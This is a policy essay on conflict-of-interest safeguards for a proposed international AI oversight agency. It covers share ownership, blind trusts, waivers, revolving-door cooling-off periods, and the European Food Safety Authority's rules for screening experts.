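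Recusal lets the agency employ an expert who keeps her shares but stands aside from decisions that they could affect. This works for an analyst with a stake in one company that she rarely deals with, but not for a head of licensing. The value of a developer's shares depends on its own test results, its competitors' results and the general standards that all of them must meet. In an industry of perhaps six firms, a conscientious head of licensing with shares in one would have to stand aside from nearly every decision.

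In a blind trust, an independent trustee sells the owner's assets and buys others without telling her which, so she eventually stops knowing which decisions would make her richer. Because she knows what she put in, US rules treat each original asset as still hers until the trustee reports that it is gone or worth less than $1,000. If the original assets are shares nobody can sell, the owner knows that the trustee still has them, and the trust hides nothing from her. Blind trusts suit people with a broad portfolio of listed shares, which few young AI engineers have.

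Divestment, which means selling or giving up the holding, removes the financial interest. The owner may have to pay tax, accept a poor price and miss any later growth. Divestment does not remove friendships with former colleagues or hopes of returning to the company.

A ban on holdings applies the same remedy to everyone in a given post and forbids new purchases, so nobody has to decide whether a $30,000 holding is large enough to matter. The European Food Safety Authority bans its scientific experts from investing in companies whose products it assesses. However, a ban can catch trivial holdings, and its list of companies goes out of date, which would happen quickly in AI.

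### Existing rules and their thresholds

Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, the main US law on officials' investments, employees of the executive branch commit a crime if they take a personal and substantial part in a matter that they know affects their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse or minor child count too, as do those of an outside employer or a firm with which the official is negotiating a job. The law doesn't forbid owning any investment. An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the matter or seek a waiver.

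Small holdings in listed companies are exempt. An official can work on a case involving a company, such as its licence application, if the family's shares in the affected companies are worth no more than $15,000. For general rules that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies together. If a decision moved a share price by 10%, a family with $15,000 in shares would gain or lose $1,500, which is unlikely to sway many people.

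These exemptions do not cover shares in private companies, so even $5,000 of OpenAI stock would not be exempt. An AI agency should keep this distinction because private shares have no daily market price and a small stake can become a large one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's earliest staff shares rose more than a hundredfold in seven years, which would turn a $15,000 holding into more than $1.5 million.

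The United States also lets officials who must sell shares defer capital gains tax if they obtain a certificate of divestiture before selling and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax is deferred until they sell those investments. Temporary advisers classed as special government employees do not qualify. An international agency could not offer this deferral itself, because its member states control their own taxes, but those states could agree to it when they set up the agency.

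The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further than the criminal statute by barring many of its employees from owning securities in companies on a published list, which includes reactor operators and manufacturers. The ban also covers spouses and minor children, and new appointees normally have 90 days to sell. An AI agency could easily adopt a similar list, but the deadline would be harder to copy because most power companies are publicly traded, whereas OpenAI might not hold a share sale within 90 days.

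An agency within the UN system would probably inherit the UN's financial disclosure programme. Senior staff, and those who handle purchasing or investments, file a confidential statement every year. It covers assets worth $10,000 or more and debts of $50,000 or more, including those of spouses and dependent children. Reviewers look for conflicts and may advise staff to sell assets or recuse themselves. The programme decides who must file largely by rank, which would be a mistake in an AI agency. The person best placed to make a test easier may be a junior engineer who chooses the questions, so the agency should require statements from anyone who works on a test, a standard or a licence.

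### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, which let him keep that job but limited him to 130 days of government work a year.

Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and Craft divested more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks himself. He also sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

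Two waivers allowed him to work on policy that could affect the investments he kept. The White House counsel signed the cryptocurrency waiver in March 2025, and it covered general matters affecting the whole industry. The Lever noted that it came a month after President Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the AI waiver to June, but the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both waivers to March. The waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his work, which is close to the statute's test.

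Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. In a May 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that outsiders could not verify the facts in the waiver because Sacks's disclosure form was not public. In September, she and seven other members of Congress asked how many days he had worked, noting that he would have passed the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days on which he did government work.

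Sacks called the New York Times investigation a hoax. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the newspaper that the conflict-of-interest narrative was false and that he had complied with the rules for special government employees. She said the ethics office had determined which types of AI investment he should sell and which he could keep, and that serving in government had cost him money. By July 2026 he had left the post and was co-chairing the president's science council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

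None of this shows that Sacks changed a policy to enrich himself, and he may well have lost money by selling early. But the public could not check, because the White House appointed him, judged his conflicts and counted the days he worked. The "not so substantial" test is also too loose for very rich people. If the official granting a waiver compares a holding with the owner's total wealth, a person with $1 billion could keep $5 million of shares because they are only half a percent of his fortune.

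An AI agency will probably need some waivers, since an emergency could require the one expert who understands a particular model. Each waiver should cover a single task and have a dollar limit and an end date. A committee that did not hire the expert should decide whether to grant it, and the agency should publish the waiver and the expert's holdings before work starts.

### Holdings that are harder to classify

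The value of options can be more sensitive to the agency's decisions than the value of shares. Suppose an official has the right to buy shares at $80 when the market price is $88. She could make $8 a share today, but nothing if the price fell by 10%. The agency should therefore count the full value of the shares an option covers, not just the profit available that day.

An official who invests in a venture fund usually cannot make it sell its shares in one company. If the fund owns part of a frontier developer, the official has to give up the whole stake in the fund or recuse herself from matters affecting that developer. If an official's spouse works for a developer, new shares may vest every few months. The agency can require the couple to sell them as they vest, but it cannot ask the spouse to resign. It should keep the official away from matters affecting that developer, and should not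 appoint her to a post where that would be impossible.

Index funds create a milder conflict of interest, but almost everyone has it. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares will reach ordinary pension plans through such funds over time. US rules exempt diversified funds, however much an official owns. An official might have a $900,000 pension with 3% in one developer and 30% in AI-related companies altogether. A decision that cut the developer's value by 10% would cost the official $2,700, but one that cut the value of all the AI-related companies by 10% would cost $27,000. The exemption is reasonable for inspectors who test individual models, but the few officials who can propose limits on the whole industry should hold government bonds or funds that exclude technology companies.

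Giving shares to charity does not always end the conflict of interest. Many OpenAI employees moved shares into donor-advised funds, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. In such a fund, a charity owns the assets but the donor recommends who receives the money. The donor doesn't profit if the shares rise, but she may care a great deal about how much her favourite cause gets. She should ask the fund to sell the shares, or give up her advisory role if it refuses. Shares she has promised to charity but not yet given are still hers and should count in full.

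The agency also has to decide how far to extend its list beyond the developers. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.30 a share on 20 November, Amazon's stake was worth roughly $175 billion. If Amazon were worth $2.5 trillion, a $100,000 holding in Amazon would include about $7,000 of Anthropic. Amazon would also gain as a cloud supplier if Anthropic bought more computing from it. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell to many developers, so their shares matter most for officials who set limits on computing power. The list should include these suppliers for those officials, while the ordinary small-holding exemption would be enough for most other staff.

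### A recruit with $6 million of equity

Suppose the agency wants to hire an engineer from a private AI lab, at $200,000 a year, to test frontier models. She has $4 million of vested shares and $2 million of unvested equity. Almost the whole sale price would be taxable gain, her tax rate is 25%, and the lab will hold its next share sale in a year. If the lab allows a private sale sooner, outside buyers will pay 20% less. These figures are illustrative.

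A recruit who resigns from a lab with $2 million in unvested equity loses it whichever rule on shares the agency chooses. The loss equals ten years of her new salary. The lab might offer to let the equity keep vesting while she works at the agency, but she would then be receiving money from a firm she tests, and the agency should refuse to hire her on those terms. The agency could not easily make up the loss itself, because doing so for 50 such recruits would cost $100 million, half of a $200 million annual budget.

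| Rule | What she must do about the $4 million | Further cost to her | Her stake when she starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | Report it to the ethics office | Almost none | $4 million |
| Public disclosure | Let the agency publish it | Loss of privacy | $4 million |
| Recusal | Avoid work affecting the lab or its rivals | Most of the job she came to do | $4 million |
| Blind trust | Hand it to a trustee | Perhaps $20,000 a year in fees | $4 million, since the trustee cannot yet sell |
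| Divestment within a year | Sell in the lab's next sale | $1 million in tax, and any growth after the sale | $4 million, falling to zero |
| Ban from the first day | Sell privately now, or wait a year to join | An $800,000 discount and $800,000 in tax, or a year's delay | Zero |

She would probably owe the tax whenever she sold, so selling now partly just means paying it sooner. A certificate like the American one would postpone it. The discount is a real loss, because a private sale would leave her with $2.4 million after tax, compared with $3 million in the lab's own sale at today's price.

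People who test models should be banned from owning shares in AI companies, but applying the ban from the first day could mean losing a good engineer. It would be better to hire her now, keep her off any work that affects AI companies' share prices, and have her sign an irrevocable instruction to sell all her shares in the lab's next sale. She could spend the year building internal software or training inspectors. This would underuse a specialist, but she would be available for testing once her shares were sold.

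The plan still depends on the lab, which could postpone its share sale, exclude former employees or refuse to approve a private buyer. A developer could use these powers to obstruct a strict inspector and help a friendly one. Member states should therefore require developers to buy back the shares of anyone who leaves for the agency, within 90 days and at the price of the last company-run sale. Fixing the price in advance would prevent a developer from paying extra as a reward. Large labs could afford this, since a $4 million buyback is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on its staff's shares in August.

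## Cooling-off periods for staff who move between the agency and AI firms

An engineer who has sold all her shares in her old lab may still hope to return to it or join a competitor. The agency would need two cooling-off rules to slow this movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, known as the revolving door. An entry rule would temporarily stop a recruit from working on her former employer's files, because she may still share its point of view. An exit rule would temporarily bar departing staff from joining or lobbying for a regulated firm, because the prospect of a job there could affect their work before they leave.

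### Rules for people who join

The entry rule is easier to enforce because the agency decides what its employees work on. US ethics rules are a reasonable starting point. Under them, for a year after leaving a company, a new federal official should normally stay out of any case to which that company is a party, unless an ethics officer decides that the government's need for her outweighs doubts about her impartiality. The period is two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 before she started. EU institutions also have rules for people who join them, as the campaign group Access Info noted in a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

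The agency could set a cooling-off period of one year for ordinary testers and two years for managers and anyone who signs licences. An engineer who helped to train a model should never test it, however long ago she left the lab, because she would be assessing her own work.

Deciding which firms the rule should cover is harder. A recruit from one lab may be too harsh on its competitors, but if the agency kept her away from all six developers, she would have nothing to do. The agency could let her test competitors' models as long as a colleague from a different background also signs the result.

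Barring new staff from evaluating a former employer's models for a year would have little effect on the agency's overall capacity. If 20 of its 200 technical staff had joined from one developer in the past year, the other 180 could still work on that developer's models. Small specialist teams could have more trouble. If three members of a five-person team on biological weapons had recently come from the same lab, only two could evaluate that lab's models. The other three could still explain how the lab's systems work, but should not run the tests or judge the results.

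### Rules for people who leave

The exit rules below come from the European Commission (2022), the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*, and the United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006).

| Rule | Who it covers | What a leaver may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
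| EU Staff Regulations, Article 16 | All officials | Take a job without telling the institution, which may forbid it or set conditions | 2 years |
| EU Staff Regulations, Article 16 | Senior officials | Lobby former colleagues on matters from their last three years | 1 year |
| US law, 18 U.S.C. 207 | Executive branch employees | Represent others before the government in a case they personally worked on | Life |
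| US law, 18 U.S.C. 207 | Executive branch employees | Represent others in a case under their official responsibility in their last year | 2 years |
| US law, 18 U.S.C. 207 | Senior officials | Contact their former agency on someone's behalf to seek official action | 1 year |
| UN bulletin of 2006 | Procurement staff | Work for a supplier they dealt with in their last three years | 1 year |
| UN bulletin of 2006 | Procurement staff | Contact the UN for others about procurement matters they were responsible for | 2 years |

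US law mostly restricts what former officials do in a new job and rarely stops them from taking it. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. He could not appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm* pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Such advice might be more useful to a frontier developer than having a former inspector contact the agency on its behalf, because the inspector knows which tests the agency runs and where they are weak.

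Article 16 is stronger on paper because it lets an institution forbid the job itself. It already covers officials in the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and EESC (2025) confirms that it applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff. But Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *Epic fail of EU institutions in implementation of conflict of interest rules* (2020) that institutions very rarely refuse permission, and cited three officials who went straight into lobbying or public policy jobs. A low refusal rate could also mean that staff don't seek permission for jobs they expect the institution to forbid. The agency would still do better to list prohibited jobs in writing than to leave each case to a manager who may favour a departing colleague.

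The UN's ban on working for certain suppliers is the closest model for the agency, but it covers only people involved in buying goods and services. The agency's version would restrict work for AI developers instead, and would cover people involved in testing, standard-setting and licensing. It should also cover consultants, because otherwise the agency's most sensitive work could go to people who are free to join a developer the next day.

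The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, limits how long its professional staff stay. They usually start on three-year contracts and normally serve seven years at most, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff*. The policy brings in fresh knowledge and returns trained people to their home countries, but such limits can also cause an organisation to lose expertise. The International Renewable Energy Agency, which has its own limits, described itself in its *Staff Tenure Policy* as "very vulnerable" to losing knowledge and competent staff.

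A limit on how long staff can serve would suit an AI agency badly, because it would force every inspector to look for another job, and frontier developers would be the obvious employers. The agency should instead offer permanent posts to good testers and rotate them between developers, so that nobody spends years on one firm's models.

### Whether the prospect of a job makes regulators lenient

There is evidence for two economic theories about how hoping to work in industry affects officials. One is that firms want to hire people who will do them favours, which gives officials a reason to be lenient. The other is that firms want skill, so officials have a reason to show theirs by being strict.

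In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked 1,023,669 US patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the later careers of the examiners who decided them. Most examiners who leave for private practice join law firms that file applications for inventors. These examiners had granted their future employers 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms, a gap of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points when the average grant rate was 63%.

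Other results suggest that the examiners were thinking about jobs, although they may simply have liked working with certain firms. They were also more generous to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, and the effect was strongest in years when law firms were hiring. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit almost at random, so examiners could not have picked the easy ones. The patents they gave to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

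*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases on false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the specialisation scale, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had worked on cases that brought 28% more in damages and were 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

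The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many SEC alumni. It could not include cases that the SEC never brought, where a favour would be easiest to hide. Damages also depend on the facts of a case, not only on the lawyer's effort. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) addresses the measurement of both incentives and oversight.

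The patent study is probably the better guide to an AI agency's licensing decisions. A patent examiner can help a firm that may hire her by granting its application, and a licensing officer could help a developer in the same way. An SEC lawyer usually opposes a company that won't be her next employer, and a law firm that might hire her can be impressed if she wins. Testers may be somewhere in between, since a lab that wants to find faults in its own models has a reason to hire the tester who found the most.

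deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in how strict they were. This smaller sample had only 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, but it supports making the entry rule milder than the exit rule.

The agency could not rely on catching corrupt deals as a substitute for cooling-off periods. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that a bribe requires an agreement that someone can expose, whereas an official can learn from past hires that a firm rewards helpful people, without anyone promising anything.

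### Moves between governments and AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. US law did not stop her from taking the job, and at most restricted her contacts with the government on Anthropic's behalf. No public evidence suggests that she had favoured the company.

In September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research, and a government department had approved the arrangement with safeguards after a review. He gave up the chair five days after starting at Anthropic. Clifford presented this as his own decision, while The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). MPs then asked to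 see the department's assessments. ARIA does not regulate AI, so the conflict was milder than it would be for an inspector, but the private approval still did not satisfy MPs. The international agency should publish any exceptions to its job rules, along with its waivers on shares.

Developers are also hiring from the rest of government. Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials in 2026, one of them to its board, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. Better security at these companies would probably benefit the public, and a ban on every move to a developer would also block this kind of hiring.

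The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). A long ban on what people could do next would make such posts even harder to fill.

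### How long the ban should last

Each extra year of a cooling-off period reduces the temptation to favour a future employer by less than the year before. Suppose an inspector expects that doing a lab a favour will earn her a job worth an extra $1 million to her, and each year of waiting brings a 40% chance that the job disappears. Her expected gain is $600,000 with a one-year wait, $360,000 with two years and $216,000 with three. The first year reduces it by $400,000 and the third by only $144,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the chance of losing the job is the same each year.

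For the inspector, though, every year of an unpaid ban costs the same. If a lab would pay her $1 million a year and the agency pays $200,000, three years of public service cost her $2.4 million in lost earnings. A two-year unpaid ban would add another $2 million. Her skills would also go out of date during those years away from the newest models. Tabakovic and Wollmann similarly warn that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods, which could keep talented people from joining the patent office and might remove a reason to work hard.

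The length of the cooling-off period should therefore vary by job. *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of 6,430 directors and executives at large US companies, of whom 495 had come from government. More than a third of the 495 had moved within two years, but only 128 had stayed in the same sector. The study recommends varying the rules by agency, seniority and new job. An AI agency could ban testers and licensing staff from working for developers for one year after they leave, and senior managers for two years. Payroll and translation staff need no ban. Everyone should be free to join a university, and a tester could also join a company that makes no frontier models and has no large stake in a firm that does.

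### Paying people to wait

The agency could make a ban easier to accept by paying departing staff until the ban ends. Suppose it employs 200 technical staff, each costing $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, and 15% leave each year. Twelve months' paid leave for those 30 people would cost $7.5 million a year, or just under 4% of the $200 million budget in the earlier example.

| Length of ban | What the $1 million prospect is worth | Yearly cost of paid leave |
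|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | None |
| 6 months | About $775,000 | $3.75 million |
| 12 months | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| 24 months | $360,000 | $15 million |

The 15% turnover rate is a cautious guess. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) records that 249 of its regular professional staff left in the two years to June 2025, or about 11% a year. At that rate, 22 people would leave the AI agency each year and it would pay $5.5 million. However, AI engineers get more tempting offers than most nuclear inspectors, so turnover could easily be higher than 15%.

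The agency could save money by paying only leavers who have an offer from a developer. If a third of all leavers had one, 12 months' leave would cost $2.5 million. But someone who was planning to become a professor could ask a friend at a lab for an offer and collect a year's pay. The agency could limit this by requiring a written offer and reducing payments to anyone who earns money elsewhere.

Paid leave covers rent and school fees but does not match the lab's salary, so the engineer with a $1 million offer would still lose $800,000 in a year. A lab could make up the difference with a signing bonus, which would help recruitment but cancel much of the ban's effect. The agency should therefore ask member states to prohibit bonuses that compensate for the wait. It should also pay for the leave, since an inspector on leave funded by a developer would effectively be that developer's employee.

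### Enforcing the ban after someone has left

An international agency loses most of its power over an employee when she leaves. It has no courts or police of its own, and she may live in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters. California law voids most contracts that stop people from practising their profession, so a court there would probably refuse to enforce the agency's cooling-off period.

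If a former UN procurement officer breaks the post-employment rules, the UN puts a note in her file recommending that it never employ her again. A similar sanction from an AI agency would be unlikely to deter an engineer who leaves for a lab at five times her old salary.

Withholding pay works a little better. The agency could pay a departing employee for leave month by month and stop if she joins a developer early. It could also hold back 10% of her salary until the ban ends. After four years at $200,000 a year, this would be $80,000, or only about a month's pay at the lab. The threat of losing a pension is no stronger for a 35-year-old who cannot draw it for decades.

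A firm that hires a former inspector during her ban is easier to punish than she is. The UN can bar or suspend a supplier that hires someone in breach of its rules. UN News' *Annan puts in place ‘unprecedented’ employment restrictions for UN procurement staff* described this as blacklisting. It works because suppliers want the UN's business. The AI agency has less leverage because it buys much less from developers, and it should not fail a safe model to punish a hiring decision. Member states could instead pass laws that fine developers for such hires. A US federal law could override a California law of this kind. If the United States stayed out of the agency, other member states could still make compliance with the hiring ban a condition of selling AI services in their markets.

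These laws would have to survive challenges in national courts. The European Ombudsman's *Publication of information on former senior staff* (2019) encouraged EU institutions to publish senior leavers' new jobs so that others could help enforce the lobbying ban. But the Ombudsman has stressed that work is a fundamental right, so any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. A one-year ban, with pay, on joining about six companies should be much easier to defend than an unpaid ban on working anywhere in the technology industry.

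The agency can act alone while an inspector is still on its staff. UN procurement officers may not seek or accept offers of future work from suppliers they have recently dealt with, and must report any offer immediately and stop handling that supplier's business. The agency should apply the same rule to offers from developers and dismiss anyone who hides one. It could also reopen the inspector's recent decisions about the developer that made the offer and have colleagues repeat the tests.

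## Screening scientific experts: the record of the European Food Safety Authority

Rules on shares and future jobs work best for an agency's own staff, who leave their old employer when they join. Scientific advisers usually keep their existing jobs. A professor who spends a few weeks a year on an expert panel still has her university post, her research grants and perhaps some consulting clients. The body that appoints her has to decide which of these ties it can accept.

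The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has argued with campaigners and the European Parliament for more than a decade about how to screen its scientific experts. The EU created EFSA in 2002 to assess the risks of products such as pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. Outside scientists do much of this work, on standing panels and in the working groups that draft the panels' opinions. EFSA does not license products itself, but the officials who license them rely on its opinions, so a company with a product under review has good reason to care who sits on the panel.

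### How the dispute began

EFSA published its first comprehensive independence policy in January 2012, after years of criticism. Agence Europe's *EFSA's independence policy and five-year vision* (2012) reported that some people already doubted whether the policy would restore the authority's prestige. Later that year, the European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts, one way it can put pressure on an EU agency. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted conflicts of interest among almost 60% of the experts on EFSA's panels in 2013, and among 46% in 2017.

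Many scientists used to resent the subject of independence. An interviewee in Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023) described their attitude then as "we are honourable persons, so our integrity should be taken for granted".

EFSA replied that the campaigners had counted too broadly. Its current policy, EFSA (2024), also distinguishes interests from conflicts, on the grounds that people become experts through their interests and experience. Campaigners wanted EFSA to consider an expert's ties to any company that EFSA's work affects, but EFSA mostly asked whether a tie concerned the subject of the expert's own panel.

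The definition of a conflict of interest can greatly change the percentage of experts who have one. In a hypothetical body of 200 experts, 92 have had a financial tie to the food industry in the past five years. I chose 92 to match the 46% in the 2017 count, and the other rows are invented.

| What counts as a conflict | Experts | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Any tie to the industry in the past five years | 92 | 46% |
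| Any tie in the past two years | 60 | 30% |
| A tie in the past two years that concerns the expert's own panel | 24 | 12% |
| The same, but ignoring small amounts of research money | 10 | 5% |

Each percentage is calculated correctly, but the rows define a conflict differently. A scientist who advised a sweetener company last year and now assesses pesticides has a conflict by the second row's definition but not by the third's.

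EFSA's own figures are even lower, with staff generally finding conflicts in 1% or fewer of the declarations they screen, according to Economisti Associati. But this figure counts declarations rather than people, and one expert may file several. It also leaves out scientists who never apply because they expect EFSA to reject them, and those whom staff pass over when looking for candidates. It therefore cannot show that the campaigners were wrong.

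In June 2017, EFSA's board adopted a stricter policy with two-year cooling-off periods. Martin Pigeon, a researcher quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017), welcomed the tighter rules on consultancy and management roles. He credited the board with extending the cooling-off period to research funding, which earlier drafts had left out. But Corporate Europe Observatory expected EFSA to keep judging experts' interests too narrowly.

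### The present rules

EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which have applied since 28 March 2025. Experts must declare their interests from the past five years, including any patents and memberships. They must also declare the interests of a spouse or registered partner, and of any children or parents who depend on them financially. They must update the declaration every year and within 45 days of any change, and EFSA publishes it. At the start of each meeting, they must also mention any relevant interests they have not yet declared.

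Experts must also state how much of their income comes from each tie. EFSA treats an advisory role as consultancy if it provides more than 5% of a person's annual earnings, and as employment if it provides more than 25%. This makes it harder to pass off a job as an honorary position.

EFSA's strictest rule bars people who currently work for the food industry or invest in companies that EFSA's work affects from joining any panel or working group, whatever its subject. The rule covers investments of any size, except funds that the expert cannot control. The European Chemicals Agency, by comparison, has a €10,000 threshold. EFSA applies the same ban to employees of campaign groups and other lobbying organisations with an interest in its work.

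After leaving an industry job, a scientist must wait two years before joining a panel and five years before chairing one. The two-year wait also applies to consultants, managers and members of companies' scientific advisory boards, if their work concerned the panel's subject. These periods are short by EU standards. The European Medicines Agency generally requires three years, and the European Chemicals Agency two to five.

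Shares carry no cooling-off period, so an expert could sell them one day and join a panel the next. Treating them differently from past employment makes sense, because selling shares ends the financial interest, while leaving a job does not end old loyalties.

EFSA does not count work for a public institution as a conflict if it serves the public interest, unless the expert also helps to decide how to regulate the products being assessed. An institution can qualify as public if it gets just over half its budget from public sources, so nearly half could come from companies. Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi, who studied EFSA's rules for the European Parliament in 2023, pointed out that academics do not have to declare their university's deals with industry. About half of the people Economisti Associati surveyed would support requiring this. The evaluators thought the risk was low and the paperwork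 excessive, since a professor at a large university may not know who funds other departments.

Experts also may not review their own work. A scientist can join a panel that is assessing a large body of evidence that includes one of her studies, but she must stay out of the discussion of that study. If her study is the main subject of the review, she cannot join.

### The limit on private research money

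A scientist can receive research money from industry and still join a panel, but private sources may provide no more than 25% of her research funds on the panel's subject over the previous two years. The calculation includes money her institution manages for her benefit and research funds that benefit close family members.

The 25% figure has no scientific basis. Economisti Associati calls it conventional and reports that EFSA wanted a number partly to make experts work out how much private money they had. Parliament has objected that any private funding should trigger a cooling-off period. Scientists reply that the EU itself encourages universities to do research with companies.

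The rule also has a large exception: company contributions to projects within publicly funded programmes do not count towards the limit. EFSA reasons that such programmes serve the public interest, but Economisti Associati found it unclear how staff check this for regional and local programmes. A scientist may also feel just as grateful to a company that paid for her laboratory through a public programme as to one that paid directly.

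### Who checks, and what happens to people who hide a conflict

The scientific unit that runs an EFSA panel first checks each expert's declaration and decides whether any of the interests are a problem. The legal unit then reviews that decision and can overrule it. This procedure is safer than WHO's for outside organisations, in which the manager who wants an engagement makes the final decision. A scientific unit short of toxicologists will be tempted to overlook a toxicologist's consulting work, but the legal unit doesn't have to find a replacement.

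The second step adds to the staff time spent on screening. Economisti Associati's *Review of the Decision of the Executive Director* (2021) found that EFSA used more staff time on screening than similar EU bodies did, partly because its two units had to consult each other. The legal unit could not do the screening alone because it lacked the scientific knowledge to judge which interests overlapped with a panel's work.

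An expert breaks the rules if she fails to declare an interest that would have been a conflict. EFSA can reprimand her, suspend her for six months to a year, or dismiss her and ban her from its work for up to ten years. The penalty depends on whether she acted deliberately, how much the interest was worth and what role she had. If EFSA suspends or dismisses her, it must also review the opinions she worked on and say how far she influenced them.

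EFSA's checks found only six serious omissions in experts' declarations of interests from 2018 to 2022. However, the checks compared the declarations with the experts' own CVs, so they would have missed anyone who left the same job off both.

### Hearing experts and waivers

EFSA sometimes needs information that only someone with a conflict of interest can provide. It can invite that person as a hearing expert, who may give a presentation and answer questions but may not draft the opinion, join the panel's discussion or vote. Hearing experts must file a declaration of interests, which EFSA publishes but does not screen, because it already assumes that they may have a conflict.

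Critics say that letting company employees present to a panel gives industry a back door. They have a point, because a good presentation can influence a panel even if the speaker leaves before the discussion. But the panel at least knows who employs the speaker and can ask her for evidence. If it refused to hear her, it would still need the knowledge it lacks.

A waiver goes further by allowing someone with a conflict to help draft an opinion. EFSA can grant one only if that person's knowledge is essential, staff have found no suitable alternative, and a hearing would not be enough. Waivers cover working groups and the meetings that review pesticide assessments, but not the panels that adopt opinions. People with current industry jobs or investments cannot get one. The recipient may not lead the group or act as its rapporteur, the member who prepares the text. EFSA must record the waiver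 in the minutes and the published opinion.

EFSA granted waivers for about 0.2% of the declarations it screened in 2022, and fewer than 12 a year from 2018 to 2022. Hearing experts rose from 4.5% of declarations to 10.8% over the same period. Economisti Associati suggests that stricter rules may have led EFSA to use more of them. If so, some of the scientists whom the rules removed from working groups were still contributing, but with less influence over the text.

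### What the evaluation found

EFSA hired the consultancy Economisti Associati to evaluate how the 2017 policy had worked from 2018 to 2022. The report went to EFSA's board in December 2023. The cover of its summary is misdated October 2020 instead of October 2023.

The evaluators held 37 interviews and received 256 usable responses to a survey with a 7% response rate. Most of this evidence came from people close to EFSA. Staff and board members gave 22 of the interviews. Members of EFSA's forum for industry, campaigners and other outside groups gave only three interviews and 13 of the survey responses.

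Within this group, EFSA's reputation had improved. More than 80% of respondents had a positive view of its independence, and 89% of those who could make the comparison thought it had become better at protecting its scientific work over ten years. Parliament's complaints also became fewer and less specific. But only 49% thought campaign groups saw EFSA as independent, and some of those groups dismissed the new policy as public relations.

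The wider public seems not to have noticed. In a 2019 EU survey, only 21% of citizens agreed that scientific advice on food risks was independent of commercial and political interests. The question had changed since the 2010 survey, so the results cannot be compared precisely, but the evaluators found no sign that public confidence had grown.

EFSA's better reputation does not prove that its opinions became less biased. To measure the policy's effect, the evaluators would have had to apply the new rules to the experts who served before 2017 and count how many failed. They concluded that this would be too difficult because the old declarations lacked much of the necessary information. Even if they had done it, they would have measured how many experts had conflicts of interest, not whether the opinions were biased.

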